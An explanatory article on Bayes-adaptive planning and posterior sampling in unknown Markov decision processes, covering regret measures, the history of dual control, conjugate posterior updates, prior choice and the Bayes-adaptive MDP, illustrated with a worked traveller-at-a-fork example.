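# Bayes-Adaptive Planning and Posterior Sampling in Unknown Markov Decision Processes

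## What does it mean to plan in an environment whose rules are unknown?

Bayes-adaptive planning is a way for an agent, such as a robot, a piece of software or a person, to choose actions in an environment whose rules it does not know. The agent starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible environments, and looks for the behaviour that earns the most reward on average over that distribution. The subject belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with learning from rewards by trial and error, and has older roots in control engineering and operations research. The exact solution is easy to write down but usually takes far too much computation to find. Posterior sampling takes much less. The agent draws one possible environment at random from its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then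 revises its beliefs.

*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) uses an online shop as an example of such a problem. The shop suggests one product after another to a customer, who may buy, keep browsing or check out. It wants the largest profit per visit, but it does not know how customers respond to each suggestion and can find out only by making suggestions.

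### When the rules are known

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has S states and A actions. Taking action a in state s earns an average reward of r(s,a) and moves the agent to state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a). The next-state probabilities for one state-action pair form a row of P. The Markov assumption is that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

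The agent acts in episodes of H steps, where H is called the horizon, and the environment returns to a start state after each episode. Over K episodes the agent takes T = KH steps. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and its value V is the expected sum of rewards from a given state and step to the end of the episode. A good policy must depend on the step as well as the state. With one step left, an agent should choose the action with the highest immediate reward, but with twenty left it may have time to take a detour toward a larger one.

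If r and P are known, one line is enough to find the best policy. It is the Bellman equation, which bears the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman:

$$V^*_h(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,V^*_{h+1}(s')\Big],\qquad V^*_{H+1}(s)=0.$$

The agent calculates the values backwards from the last step, H. Nothing follows that step, so the best action there is the one with the highest immediate reward. The agent then puts the values for step H into the right-hand side to get the values for step H − 1, and so on back to the start. This takes about HS²A multiplications. With 100 states, 10 actions and a horizon of 50, that is five million, which a laptop does in a fraction of a second.

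A traveller starts every episode at a fork. The known road always leads to a town with a reward of 0.55. The unknown road leads to a good town, with a reward of 1, with probability p, and otherwise to a bad town, with a reward of 0. Each episode has two steps, in which the traveller chooses a road and then collects the reward. We can find the value of the fork by working backwards from the towns, which are worth 0.55, 1 and 0. The known road is therefore worth 0.55, the unknown road is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, and the fork is worth the larger of the two. A traveller who knew p would only need to compare it with 0.55.

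A planner who knows the MDP also doesn't need a memory. In *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026), Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues note that letting a policy depend on the whole history of observations does not improve it in this case. The current state already contains everything that matters for the future.

### Exploring and exploiting

The traveller now makes the journey three times without knowing p, which is the same in all three episodes. Before the first episode, she considers every value of p between 0 and 1 equally likely.

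The obvious approach, which control engineers call certainty equivalence, is to replace the unknown number with its best estimate and solve the resulting MDP as if the estimate were correct. The traveller's estimate of p is 0.5, which is less than 0.55, so she takes the known road. She learns nothing about the other road, so her estimate stays at 0.5 and she takes the known road in every later episode, even if p is in fact 0.95 and she is giving up 0.40 each time. Duff and Barto, in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*, trace this heuristic for MDPs to a 1965 report by Cozzolino, Gonzalez-Zubieta and Miller, who recognized that if a very good policy looks bad at the outset, the heuristic may never produce the data that would correct that impression.

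This is the conflict between exploring and exploiting. Exploiting means taking the action that looks best on present knowledge, and exploring means taking another action to learn from it. In the first episode, exploring lowers the traveller's expected reward for that journey by 0.05, from 0.55 to 0.5, but what she learns can guide two more journeys. In the third episode, exploring lowers it by the same amount with no benefit, because no journeys remain in which to use the information. The right amount of exploration therefore depends on the time remaining, the size of the uncertainty, and the size of the possible gain. If the known road had an expected reward of 0.99, the unknown road would hardly be worth trying over so few episodes.

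### Averaging over the prior

The best policy usually depends on the unknown rules, so choosing the best compromise requires a criterion that does not. Van Hee (1978), in a monograph on controlling Markov chains with partly unknown transition probabilities, pointed out that, except in trivial cases, no single strategy does at least as well as all others for every value of the unknown parameter. At the fork, for example, the best plan is never to try the unknown road if p is 0, and never to take the other one if p is 1.

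The Bayes-adaptive objective settles the matter by averaging. Write f for the prior, a probability distribution over MDPs. A random draw from f fixes the true MDP M, which the agent never sees. It sees only the states and rewards that M produces. The objective is the expected total reward over both kinds of chance, the draw of M and the events inside it:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{M\sim f}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{M,\pi}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_{k,h}\Big]\Big],$$

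where $r_{k,h}$ is the reward at step h of episode k. The policy π may now depend on the whole history: every state, action and reward so far, in this episode and all earlier ones. A policy of that kind can say "try the unknown road first, and let the outcome decide the next journey", which no rule based on the fork alone can express. The Bayes-optimal policy is the history-dependent policy with the largest J.

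The formula contains no exploration bonus. The optimal policy still explores because an early observation can change later actions, whose rewards are part of the sum. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, also notes that, with exact inference, the prior alone determines the optimal learning algorithm. The designer therefore expresses all their judgement through the prior and has no exploration bonus to tune.

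The obvious objection to the criterion is that someone has to choose f. Van Hee allowed two interpretations of f. It can describe what the decision maker believes about the unknown parameter, or it can weight the parameter values by how much the decision maker cares about doing well in each. The second interpretation requires no beliefs, but the decision maker still has to supply numerical weights.

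One could avoid the prior by choosing the policy whose lowest expected reward over all possible MDPs is highest. At the fork, that policy always takes the known road and so never learns whether the unknown road is better. The known road guarantees 1.65 over three episodes whatever p is, and any policy with some chance of using the unknown road earns less than that if p is 0. Van Hee, who rejected this criterion, wrote that it had "some odd implications".

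The difficulty largely goes away if the agent acts forever and cares only about its long-run average reward. Van Hee reports that several authors in the 1970s could construct strategies for this setting that were at least as good as all others for every parameter value. Exploration that takes up a vanishing share of an endless run does not lower the average reward. Over three journeys, or three thousand, it does, and how much exploration is worthwhile depends on the prior.

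### Full knowledge, the Bayes-optimal value and regret

The first of three yardsticks is the value with full knowledge: what an agent would earn on average if someone told it the true MDP before it began. For the traveller this is 3 × E[max(p, 0.55)]. With probability 0.55 the true p lies below 0.55, and she takes the known road for 0.55. With probability 0.45 it lies above, where it averages 0.775, and she takes the other road. One journey is worth

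0.55 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.775 = 0.65125,

and three are worth 1.954.

No real traveller can count on earning the full-knowledge value, because her first choice cannot depend on a number she does not know. The second benchmark, the Bayes-optimal value, is the most that any policy can earn on average without being told that number, which makes it the largest value of J. For the traveller it lies between 1.65, which she gets by never leaving the known road, and 1.954. The gap between the Bayes-optimal value and the full-knowledge value is the loss caused by not knowing the number, and no policy can avoid it.

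Regret, the third yardstick, measures a policy by its shortfall. In a particular MDP M it is the reward lost compared with an agent that knew M from the start:

$$\text{Regret}(M,\pi)=K\,V^*_M-\mathbb{E}_{M,\pi}\Big[\sum_{k,h} r_{k,h}\Big],$$

where $V^*_M$ is the best possible value of one episode in M. Definitions differ slightly. Belomestny and colleagues subtract the rewards the agent actually received, luck included. Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, subtract the expected value, in the true MDP, of the policy the agent chose for each episode. The two agree on average.

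Since M is unknown, this quantity needs a summary over the possible MDPs, and there are two in common use:

$$\text{Bayesian regret}=\mathbb{E}_{M\sim f}\big[\text{Regret}(M,\pi)\big],\qquad \text{worst-case regret}=\max_{M\in\mathcal{M}}\text{Regret}(M,\pi),$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is a class of MDPs, for instance all those with S states, A actions and horizon H. Three simple policies for the fork, none of which learns anything, are enough to show that the two can disagree.

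| Policy | Expected total | Bayesian regret | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the known road | 1.650 | 0.304 | 1.350 (at p = 1) |
| Always the unknown road | 1.500 | 0.454 | 1.650 (at p = 0) |
| A fair coin toss each time | 1.575 | 0.379 | 0.825 (at p = 0) |

The known road has the lowest Bayesian regret of the three, but the coin has by far the lowest worst-case regret because it is never wrong more than half the time.

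In every row, the expected total J and the Bayesian regret add up to 1.954, the full-knowledge value. This value does not depend on the policy, so the Bayes-optimal policy, which maximises J, also minimises Bayesian regret. The Bayesian agent, by maximising expected reward, therefore minimises average regret over the possible environments. The regret minimiser that textbooks often contrast with it, as Murphy does in a table, minimises the maximum regret instead.

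An algorithm can have small Bayesian regret and still perform very badly in an MDP to which the prior gives little weight, so Bayesian regret is only as trustworthy as the prior. A bound on worst-case regret is a stronger guarantee because it also bounds Bayesian regret under every prior on the same class. However, an algorithm built for the hardest MDP may explore far more than a typical one requires. Osband and colleagues called Bayesian regret a natural measure of performance, but acknowledged that the literature more often bounds worst-case regret.

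### Where the idea came from

The Bayes-adaptive formulation predates the current use of the term "reinforcement learning". In *Dynamic Programming and Adaptive Processes*, a report revised in February 1959, Bellman and Kalaba sorted decision problems into levels. At level zero, the effects of actions are certain. At the first level, they are random with known probabilities, and at the second, the probabilities are fixed but unknown. For the second level, they enlarged the state to include both the system's physical position and an "information pattern", a record of what the controller had learnt. The Bellman equation could then be applied to the enlarged state as before.

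Their example resembles the traveller's problem. A random disturbance equals 1 with unknown probability p and 0 otherwise. The controller has a prior on p, and two counts summarise the history, the number of ones and the number of zeros seen so far. That November, *On adaptive control processes* (Bellman and Kalaba, 1959) presented the approach to engineers as a step towards control devices that learn from experience.

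In the Soviet Union Feldbaum reached the same problem in 1960 and 1961 and gave it the name dual control, because an action has two effects: it steers the system, and it changes what the controller will know. Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, treat his idea as the one that machine learning now calls Bayesian reinforcement learning, and illustrate it with a system simple enough to follow by hand. The next position is x′ = ax + bu + noise, where u is the push that the controller applies and b, the strength of its effect, is uncertain with variance σ². If the noise has variance Q, the variance of b after one push falls to

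$$\frac{\sigma^2 Q}{u^2\sigma^2+Q}.$$

A push of zero leaves the uncertainty about b at σ², and a harder push gives more information. A controller that looks only one step ahead pushes more gently the less sure it is of b. When it is very unsure, it barely pushes and learns almost nothing, so it stays unsure. Control theorists call this the turn-off phenomenon, and the traveller who never leaves the known road is stuck for a similar reason.

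Bar-Shalom and Tse proved that, for linear systems with quadratic costs, certainty equivalence is optimal if and only if the controls do not affect the variance of the estimation error. Probing gains nothing when the controls have no such effect. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) connects this theorem to recent work on exploration.

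Operations researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied the version with finitely many states. Silver (1963), in *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities or Rewards*, put a prior on each row of the transition matrix, using a family of distributions that is easy to update from observed transitions. Martin (1967), in *Bayesian Decision Problems and Markov Chains*, a book that began as an MIT doctoral thesis, is the early work that later authors cite most often for computing solutions. According to van Hee, Martin's examples took a great deal of computer time even with only two states and two actions.

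The subject reached reinforcement learning largely through Michael Duff. In the 1990s he and Andrew Barto used the word "hyperstate" for Bellman and Kalaba's pair of physical state and information pattern. They observed that, given a prior, the conflict between exploring and exploiting had been resolved in principle since 1959. Duff (2002) used the phrase "Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes" in the subtitle of *Optimal learning*, his dissertation at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. There he sought approximations, because the number of hyperstates grows exponentially with the planning horizon.

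## How do observed transitions and rewards update the prior?

After every step, the agent needs the posterior, whether it then plans over its beliefs or samples from them. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data under each candidate MDP, and rescales the product so that it sums to one. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues point out that this rescaling generally requires a difficult integral over all parameter values. A conjugate prior avoids the integral because its posterior belongs to the same family, so an observation changes only a few numbers. Silver's 1963 approach, which gives each row of the transition matrix a conjugate prior, is still standard.

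The likelihood of a history is a product with one factor for each chosen action, each next state and each reward. The agent chooses its actions based on the history, without access to the true MDP, so the action factors are the same under every candidate MDP and cancel when we normalize the posterior. Only the transition and reward probabilities remain, and we can group them by state-action pair.

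### Counting transitions

Take one row, the next-state probabilities $p=(p_1,\dots,p_S)$ of one state-action pair. Suppose the agent has tried this pair n times and has landed $n_i$ times in state i. The probability of that sequence is $p_1^{n_1}p_2^{n_2}\cdots p_S^{n_S}$, whatever the order of the landings. The Dirichlet distribution, with positive parameters $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_S$, has a density of the same form, a product of powers of the same probabilities. Multiplying the two adds the exponents:

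$$\underbrace{\prod_i p_i^{\,n_i}}_{\text{likelihood}}\times\underbrace{\prod_i p_i^{\,\alpha_i-1}}_{\text{prior}}=\prod_i p_i^{\,\alpha_i+n_i-1}.$$

The right-hand side is again a Dirichlet density, with parameters $c_i=\alpha_i+n_i$. The update therefore only adds one to a counter after each transition, and the prior parameters act like counts of imagined earlier transitions. The posterior mean of $p_i$ is $m_i=c_i/C$, where $C=\sum_i c_i$. This is also the probability that the next transition goes to state $i$.

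Suppose there are three possible next states and the prior parameters are (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). After five transitions, four to state 1, one to state 2 and none to state 3, the posterior parameters are (13/3, 4/3, 1/3). They add up to 6, so the posterior mean is (0.722, 0.222, 0.056). Because of the prior, these probabilities are slightly closer to equal than the observed frequencies of 0.8, 0.2 and 0, and state 3 keeps some probability although none of the five transitions reached it.

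The traveller's unknown road has a row with two entries, p for the good town and 1 − p for the bad one. Her belief that all values of p are equally likely is a Dirichlet distribution with parameters (1, 1), whose density is flat because both exponents are zero. With two outcomes, this is also called a beta distribution. A trip that ends in the good town changes the parameters to (2, 1), with mean 2/3, and a trip that ends in the bad town changes them to (1, 2), with mean 1/3. One good trip is thus enough to raise her estimate above the 0.55 that the known road yields. Before the trip, she considers the two outcomes equally likely, so her estimate afterwards will be 1/2 on average, its current value. The trip is useful because her estimate will move up or down, and her next choice can depend on the result.

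The survey by Ghavamzadeh and colleagues has a misprint in its example of this rule for a bandit, a problem with actions but no states. For an outcome y of 0 or 1, the second parameter should grow by 1 − y, but the example has y − 1.

### How uncertain a row remains

The posterior mean does not show how much the agent still has to learn. Beta(2, 2) and Beta(200, 200) beliefs both have mean 1/2, but only the first would change much after another observation.

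We can find the variance by asking how likely it is that the next two transitions both go to state i. The first does so with probability $c_i/C$. That transition adds one to the counter, so the second does so with probability $(c_i+1)/(C+1)$. The product of the two is the posterior mean of $p_i^2$, and subtracting $m_i^2$ gives the variance. The same argument with two different states gives the covariance:

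$$\mathrm{Var}(p_i)=\frac{m_i(1-m_i)}{C+1},\qquad \mathrm{Cov}(p_i,p_j)=-\frac{m_i m_j}{C+1}.$$

The covariance is negative because the entries of a row add up to one, so if one is larger, the others must be smaller in total. In the three-state example, the standard deviations are 0.169, 0.157 and 0.087. *EUBRL* (2025), a method that uses this kind of uncertainty to steer exploration, adds up the variances over the row. Their sum is at most 1/(C + 1). In this example, the bound is 0.143 and the actual sum is 0.061. For a row that always leads to the same state, the sum falls faster than the bound, roughly as 1/n², because its observations never conflict.

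A planner cares about a row only through the expected value of the next state, $p\cdot V=\sum_i p_iV_i$, where $V_i$ is the value of landing in state i. Suppose for the moment that V is known. Adding up the variances and covariances with weights $V_iV_j$ gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(p\cdot V)=\frac{1}{C+1}\Big[\sum_i m_iV_i^2-\Big(\sum_i m_iV_i\Big)^2\Big].$$

The bracketed term is the variance of V when the next state follows the mean row, so the uncertainty is that variance divided by the total count plus one. If every successor has the same value, the bracketed term is zero, and the agent gains nothing from learning the row, however little it knows about it.

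Suppose instead that the three states are worth 1, 2 and 10. The expected next value is 1.72, with a standard deviation of 0.77. Nearly a third of that expected value comes from state 3, which the agent has never reached. If state 3 were worth only 2, the same five observations would give a standard deviation of 0.17. *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (Song, Wang and Zhou, 2026) proves the large-sample version of the formula: as the number of visits n grows, the posterior of p·V approaches a normal distribution whose variance is the variance of V under the true row, divided by n. With only five visits that approximation would be poor, since the posterior for the probability of reaching state 3 is far from bell-shaped.

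In a real MDP the agent does not know V either, because the value of a state depends on the other unknown rows. The formula then describes the uncertainty one row contributes with the rest held fixed.

### Rewards with known noise

Counting works when the set of outcomes is finite. *Model based Bayesian Exploration* (Dearden, Friedman and Andre, 1999) applies it to rewards too, using a Dirichlet prior over a finite set of possible rewards. When a reward can be any number, the usual model is Gaussian. Each reward for the pair equals an unknown mean μ plus normally distributed noise with variance σ², and μ has a normal prior with mean $\mu_0$ and variance $\sigma_0^2$.

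The arithmetic is easiest with precisions. A precision is one divided by a variance, so a high precision means little uncertainty. Write λ = 1/σ² for the precision of one reward and $\lambda_0=1/\sigma_0^2$ for that of the prior. After n rewards $r_1,\dots,r_n$, the logarithm of prior times likelihood is, apart from constants,

$$-\tfrac12\lambda_0(\mu-\mu_0)^2-\tfrac12\lambda\sum_i(r_i-\mu)^2=-\tfrac12(\lambda_0+n\lambda)\,\mu^2+\Big(\lambda_0\mu_0+\lambda\sum_i r_i\Big)\mu+\text{const}.$$

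A normal density with mean $\mu_n$ and precision $\lambda_n$ has the logarithm $-\tfrac12\lambda_n\mu^2+\lambda_n\mu_n\mu$ plus a constant. Matching the two expressions gives

$$\lambda_n=\lambda_0+n\lambda,\qquad \mu_n=\frac{\lambda_0\mu_0+\lambda\sum_i r_i}{\lambda_n}.$$

The posterior precision is the sum of the prior precision and the precisions of the observed rewards, and the posterior mean is the average of the prior mean and the rewards, weighted by precision. Murphy (2007) works through this update in *Conjugate Bayesian analysis of the Gaussian distribution* and calls the pull of the posterior mean towards the prior mean "shrinkage".

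Suppose the prior on the mean reward is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, the noise variance is 1, and the observed rewards are 2, 1 and 3. The posterior precision is 1 + 3 = 4, so the posterior variance is 0.25. The posterior mean is (0 + 6)/4 = 1.5, while the plain average of the rewards is 2. Updating after each reward gives the same result, with the mean going from 0 to 1, staying at 1, and then rising to 1.5. The next reward is less predictable than the mean because its variance is the remaining 0.25 plus the noise variance of 1.

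A weakness of this model is that the posterior variance depends on the number of rewards the agent has seen but not on their values. Rewards of −50, 0 and 56 also add up to 6, so they would give the same mean of 1.5 and the same variance of 0.25, even though rewards this spread out are strong evidence against a noise variance of 1.

### Rewards with unknown noise

The remedy is to treat the noise as unknown too. The conjugate prior is then the normal-gamma distribution, with parameters m, κ, a and b. The noise precision λ follows a gamma distribution with shape a, rate b and mean a/b. Given λ, the mean reward μ is normal with mean m and precision κλ. The parameter κ acts as a count of rewards, so a belief about μ with κ = 5 is as firm as one based on five rewards.

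To derive the update, we multiply the prior by the likelihood and collect the terms that contain μ. Write r̄ for the average of the n rewards. The squared distances split in two steps:

$$\sum_i(r_i-\mu)^2=\sum_i(r_i-\bar r)^2+n(\bar r-\mu)^2,$$

$$\kappa_0(\mu-m_0)^2+n(\mu-\bar r)^2=(\kappa_0+n)(\mu-m_n)^2+\frac{\kappa_0 n(\bar r-m_0)^2}{\kappa_0+n}.$$

The term with $(\mu-m_n)^2$ gives the new normal part. Everything without μ goes into the new rate of the gamma part, and the n noise factors, each of which contributes $\lambda^{1/2}$, raise the shape by n/2. The result is

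$$m_n=\frac{\kappa_0m_0+n\bar r}{\kappa_0+n},\quad \kappa_n=\kappa_0+n,\quad a_n=a_0+\frac n2,\quad b_n=b_0+\frac12\sum_i(r_i-\bar r)^2+\frac{\kappa_0n(\bar r-m_0)^2}{2(\kappa_0+n)}.$$

The rate b grows when the rewards differ from one another or when their average differs from the prior mean, and a larger b raises the estimate of the noise. Starting from m = 0 and κ = a = b = 1, the same three rewards give the following sequence. The last two columns compare the variance of the mean reward in this model with its variance when the agent knows that the noise variance is 1.

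| Rewards so far | m | κ | a | b | Variance of μ, noise unknown | Variance of μ, noise known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | infinite | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2, 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1.5 | 4 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 0.583 | 0.25 |

The estimate of the mean reward is the same in both models, but the uncertainty after three rewards is more than twice as large when the noise is unknown. The second reward, 1, equaled the current mean and left b unchanged. The third was 2 above the mean and raised b from 2 to 3.5, so the variance of μ barely fell. With λ averaged out, μ follows a Student t-distribution, with 2a = 5 degrees of freedom after the third reward. This distribution has heavier tails than the normal. Murphy cautions that the plausible range for the mean and the noise can stay wide even after a moderate number of observations.

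Errors often arise when implementing this update in software. Murphy (2007), in *Normal Gamma model*, writes the gamma distribution with a rate b, but MATLAB's built-in function takes a scale, which is 1/b. Passing b as the scale gives a noise precision that incorrectly rises when the rewards are more spread out.

Researchers may also use a Gaussian reward model knowing that it is wrong. Osband and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and 1 in their proofs but use a normal-gamma prior in their simulations, even though a normal distribution gives some probability to rewards outside that range. For rewards that are always 0 or 1, the beta update that the traveller uses for her road is exact.

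### Independent rows

The updates so far concern one state-action pair. To handle a whole MDP, nearly everyone assumes that the prior density is a product with one factor for each row and one for each pair's reward distribution. Dearden and colleagues call this assumption parameter independence. They prove that if the prior has this product form, so does the posterior after any number of observations, because the likelihood is also a product of terms that each involve a single row or a single reward distribution.

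Because the prior treats state-action pairs as independent, each step the agent takes updates only one transition counter and the reward parameters of one pair. According to Dearden and colleagues, keeping the full posterior takes essentially the same resources as keeping point estimates. With 100 states and 10 actions there are S²A = 100,000 counters, which fit in under a megabyte. If the transition probabilities may differ at each of an episode's 50 steps, there are five million counters, and a transition at step 3 gives the agent no information about the probabilities at step 4.

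Drawing a complete MDP from the posterior is almost as easy, because the agent can draw each row separately. To draw a row, it generates a gamma-distributed number with shape $c_i$ for each successor i, then divides the S numbers by their sum. Dearden and colleagues also use this separation to keep a set of sampled MDPs up to date. After each step they redraw only the row and reward parameters of the state-action pair the agent just tried, and the updated MDPs are correct draws from the new posterior.

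The drawback of independent rows is that what the agent learns in one state doesn't change its beliefs about any other. If the traveller had ten unknown roads through the same valley and found the first nine blocked by snow, her belief about the tenth would stay at (1, 1). In Ghavamzadeh and colleagues' online shop example, a customer who adds a product of one brand to the cart probably prefers that brand in later suggestions too. An agent with independent rows would have to learn this preference separately for every cart and every product.

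One partial remedy is parameter tying, which makes chosen rows share one posterior, so that a visit to any of them updates them all. Dearden and colleagues suggest another, which is to describe each state by several attributes and model how the attributes influence one another. Such a model has fewer parameters and needs fewer examples.

When rows are dependent, *Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2012) points out, one visit may remove all uncertainty about other pairs, but experience can sometimes increase uncertainty about a pair the agent has not tried. Suppose the traveller is 90% sure that the valley is dry. If it is dry, a second road certainly leads to the good town. If it is flooded, the road is equally likely to always lead there or never lead there. Her variance for the probability that the second road leads to the good town is 0.95 × 0.05 =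 0.0475. If she learns from the first road that the valley is flooded, the variance rises to 0.25. With independent Dirichlet rows, visits to other pairs never change the variance for an untried pair.

### Choosing the prior's numbers

The choice of parameters decides how quickly observations outweigh the prior. If the prior parameters add up to $\alpha_0$, the posterior mean after n visits is

$$m_i=\frac{\alpha_0}{\alpha_0+n}\cdot\frac{\alpha_i}{\alpha_0}+\frac{n}{\alpha_0+n}\cdot\frac{n_i}{n}.$$

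The prior guess is $\alpha_i/\alpha_0$, and it carries the same weight as $\alpha_0$ real transitions. For example, the priors (1, 1), (10, 10) and (100, 100) all start with an estimate of 0.5 for p. If a traveller then reaches the good town on nine trips out of ten, her estimate rises to 0.83 with the prior (1, 1), 0.63 with (10, 10), and 0.52 with (100, 100), which is still below the 0.55 of the known road. If the road kept its 90% success rate, the traveller with the prior (100, 100) would have to take it about 30 times in total before it stopped looking worse than the known one.

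The Gaussian parameters work the same way. With known noise, the prior has the same weight as $\sigma^2/\sigma_0^2$ observed rewards, which is one reward in the example above. In the normal-gamma prior, the designer can set the strength of the two prior guesses separately, using $\kappa_0$ for the mean and $a_0$ for the noise.

The simplest choice for a row is to set every parameter to 1, which makes all possible rows equally likely. The parameters then sum to S, so the prior carries more weight the more states there are. Osband and colleagues set every parameter to 1/S in their simulations, which keeps the sum at 1 for an MDP of any size. Suppose there are 100 states and the agent has tried a state-action pair ten times, landing in the same state each time. The posterior mean probability of landing there again is 0.10 under the first prior and 0.91 under the second.

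| Prior for the row | Probability of the observed successor | Total for the 99 unseen successors |
|---|---|---|
| All parameters 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| All parameters 1/S | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Sparse-multinomial | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Under the all-ones prior, an agent that has seen ten identical outcomes still gives a 90% chance that the next one will be different. After 100 identical outcomes, it gives a 50% chance. Dearden and colleagues object to the plain Dirichlet prior because an action in most MDPs can lead to only a few states, and an agent with a large state space needs many examples to learn this. They recommend Friedman and Singer's sparse-multinomial prior, shown in the last row of the table. This prior first draws the number of possible successors, then which states they are, and then puts a Dirichlet prior on those states alone. The table assumes that every number of successors from 1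 to 100 is equally likely at the start and that the Dirichlet parameters for the chosen states are 1. Friedman and Singer's formula for the next-state probabilities requires only a sum over the possible numbers of successors.

A parameter of 1/S can also lead an agent to ignore rare successors, because a row drawn from this prior puts almost all its probability on one or a few states. Suppose that one of the 100 states is a successor with probability 0.05. Ten visits have a 60% chance of missing it. If they do, its posterior mean is 0.01/11, or about 0.0009, and fewer than 2% of rows drawn from the posterior give it a probability above 0.01. An agent that plans with such draws will nearly always act as if the state were unreachable. That does little harm if the state is ordinary, but a lot of harm if it holds the largest reward.

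A parameter of exactly zero rules the successor out. This is the right choice for a maze robot that can only move to neighbouring cells, and it greatly reduces how much the robot has to learn. If the designer wrongly rules out a successor, no amount of data can correct the error.

Osband and colleagues gave every state-action pair a prior mean reward of 1 with a pseudocount of 1, and described their prior as diffuse. But 1 is the highest reward their analysis allows, so every untried action started with the highest possible estimate. The first observed reward then counted for half of the updated estimate.

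### When the update has no closed form

The Dirichlet update depends on the likelihood being a product of powers of the unknown probabilities, and even modest structure can break this. Suppose the first road leads to the good town with probability p. A second road has two stretches, each independently open with the same probability p, and leads to the good town only if both are open. Its success probability is p². A bad trip on the second road multiplies the density of p by 1 − p² = (1 − p)(1 + p). The factor 1 − p fits the beta family, but 1 + p does not, so the posterior is no longer a beta distribution. Starting from the flat prior, it has density 1.5(1 − p²) and mean 0.375. The traveller has therefore lowered her estimate for the first road from 0.5 without taking it, which could not happen if the rows were independent, but she can no longer store her belief as two counts.

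With one unknown number, you can compute the integral by hand or on a grid. With hundreds of linked unknowns, neither is practical, and the usual tool is Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that move through the parameter values so that, in the long run, they visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The classic example, the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, proposes a value near the current one and computes prior times likelihood for both. If the result is higher for the new value, the algorithm moves there. Otherwise, it moves with probability equal to the new result divided by the current one. The integral cancels in this ratio, so the algorithm never has to compute it. From p = 0.5, a proposal of 0.6 has the ratio 0.64/0.75, so the algorithm accepts it 85% of the time.

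Osband and colleagues mention Metropolis-Hastings for posterior sampling when no closed form exists. It suits posterior sampling well because only one draw is needed per episode. However, each draw takes far more computation than with conjugate priors, because the chain needs many moves before its starting point stops affecting the result, and each move requires the likelihood of the data under the proposed MDP. Stopping early gives a draw from a distribution that only approximates the posterior.

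An alternative that takes less computation is to keep a fixed set of sampled MDPs and reweight them. After each transition, Dearden and colleagues multiply each sampled MDP's weight by the probability it gives to that transition, divided by the transition's average probability under the agent's previous beliefs. As evidence accumulates, most of the samples become implausible and the set's total weight usually falls. When it drops below a threshold, they draw new samples.

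Describing a sensible prior for a model as flexible as a neural network is difficult because a designer's knowledge rarely concerns individual weights. *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) instead puts the prior on the distribution that generates the data and derives uncertainty about the network from uncertainty about that distribution. The Dirichlet process extends the Dirichlet distribution to infinitely many outcomes and keeps its simple update, which adds one unit of weight at each observed point. Where data are sparse, the prior's base distribution determines the remaining uncertainty. Common approximations that work on the weights often understate that uncertainty in the gaps between clusters of data.

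The theory of posterior sampling does not require independent rows or conjugate priors. In *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, Goo and Hong (2026) allow a prior under which observing any part of the MDP may change the agent's beliefs about any other part. They assume that the agent can sample exactly from the posterior, and acknowledge that this may be difficult for a general prior.

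## What is the best policy under a prior, and why can it rarely be computed?

With conjugate priors, the counts and a few reward parameters contain everything in the history that matters for the future, so the Bayes-optimal policy depends only on the current state, the current posterior and the number of steps left. We can therefore replace the unknown MDP with a larger MDP whose rules are known.

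### The Bayes-adaptive MDP

A state of the larger MDP is a hyper-state (s, c), where s is the physical state and c is the table of Dirichlet parameters, with one entry $c_{s,a,s'}$ for each state, action and next state. Assume for now that the agent knows the rewards. If it takes action a in (s, c), it moves to s′ with the posterior-mean probability $c_{s,a,s'}/C_{s,a}$, where $C_{s,a}$ is the sum of the entries for s and a over all next states. The entry $c_{s,a,s'}$ then increases by one deterministically. The distribution of the next hyper-state depends only on the current one and the action, so the process is an MDP, usually called the Bayes-adaptive MDP (BAMDP).

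Planning with posterior means still accounts for uncertainty, because the means change with each observation. The traveller's chance of two good trips on the unknown road is the average of p² over her flat prior, which is 1/3. In the BAMDP, the first trip is good with probability 1/2. A good first trip moves her belief from (1, 1) to (2, 1), so the second is good with probability 2/3, and the product is also 1/3. Using 1/2 both times would give 1/4. The two calculations agree for every sequence of observations, so each policy's expected reward in the BAMDP is exactly J, its average reward over the prior.

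The Bellman equation now applies as it did to a known MDP:

$$V_t(s,c)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}\frac{c_{s,a,s'}}{C_{s,a}}\,V_{t+1}\big(s',\,c+e_{s,a,s'}\big)\Big],\qquad V_{T+1}=0,$$

where $e_{s,a,s'}$ is a table of zeros with a single one in that entry. The index t runs over all T = KH steps. At the end of an episode the physical state returns to the start, but the counts stay, so K short problems become one long one.

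If the rewards are unknown too, the hyper-state also includes their posterior, and the agent averages over both the next state and the reward it may observe. With finitely many possible rewards, this only adds counts to the hyper-state. A Gaussian reward can take any value, so a single action leads to a continuum of next hyper-states, which the agent cannot list.

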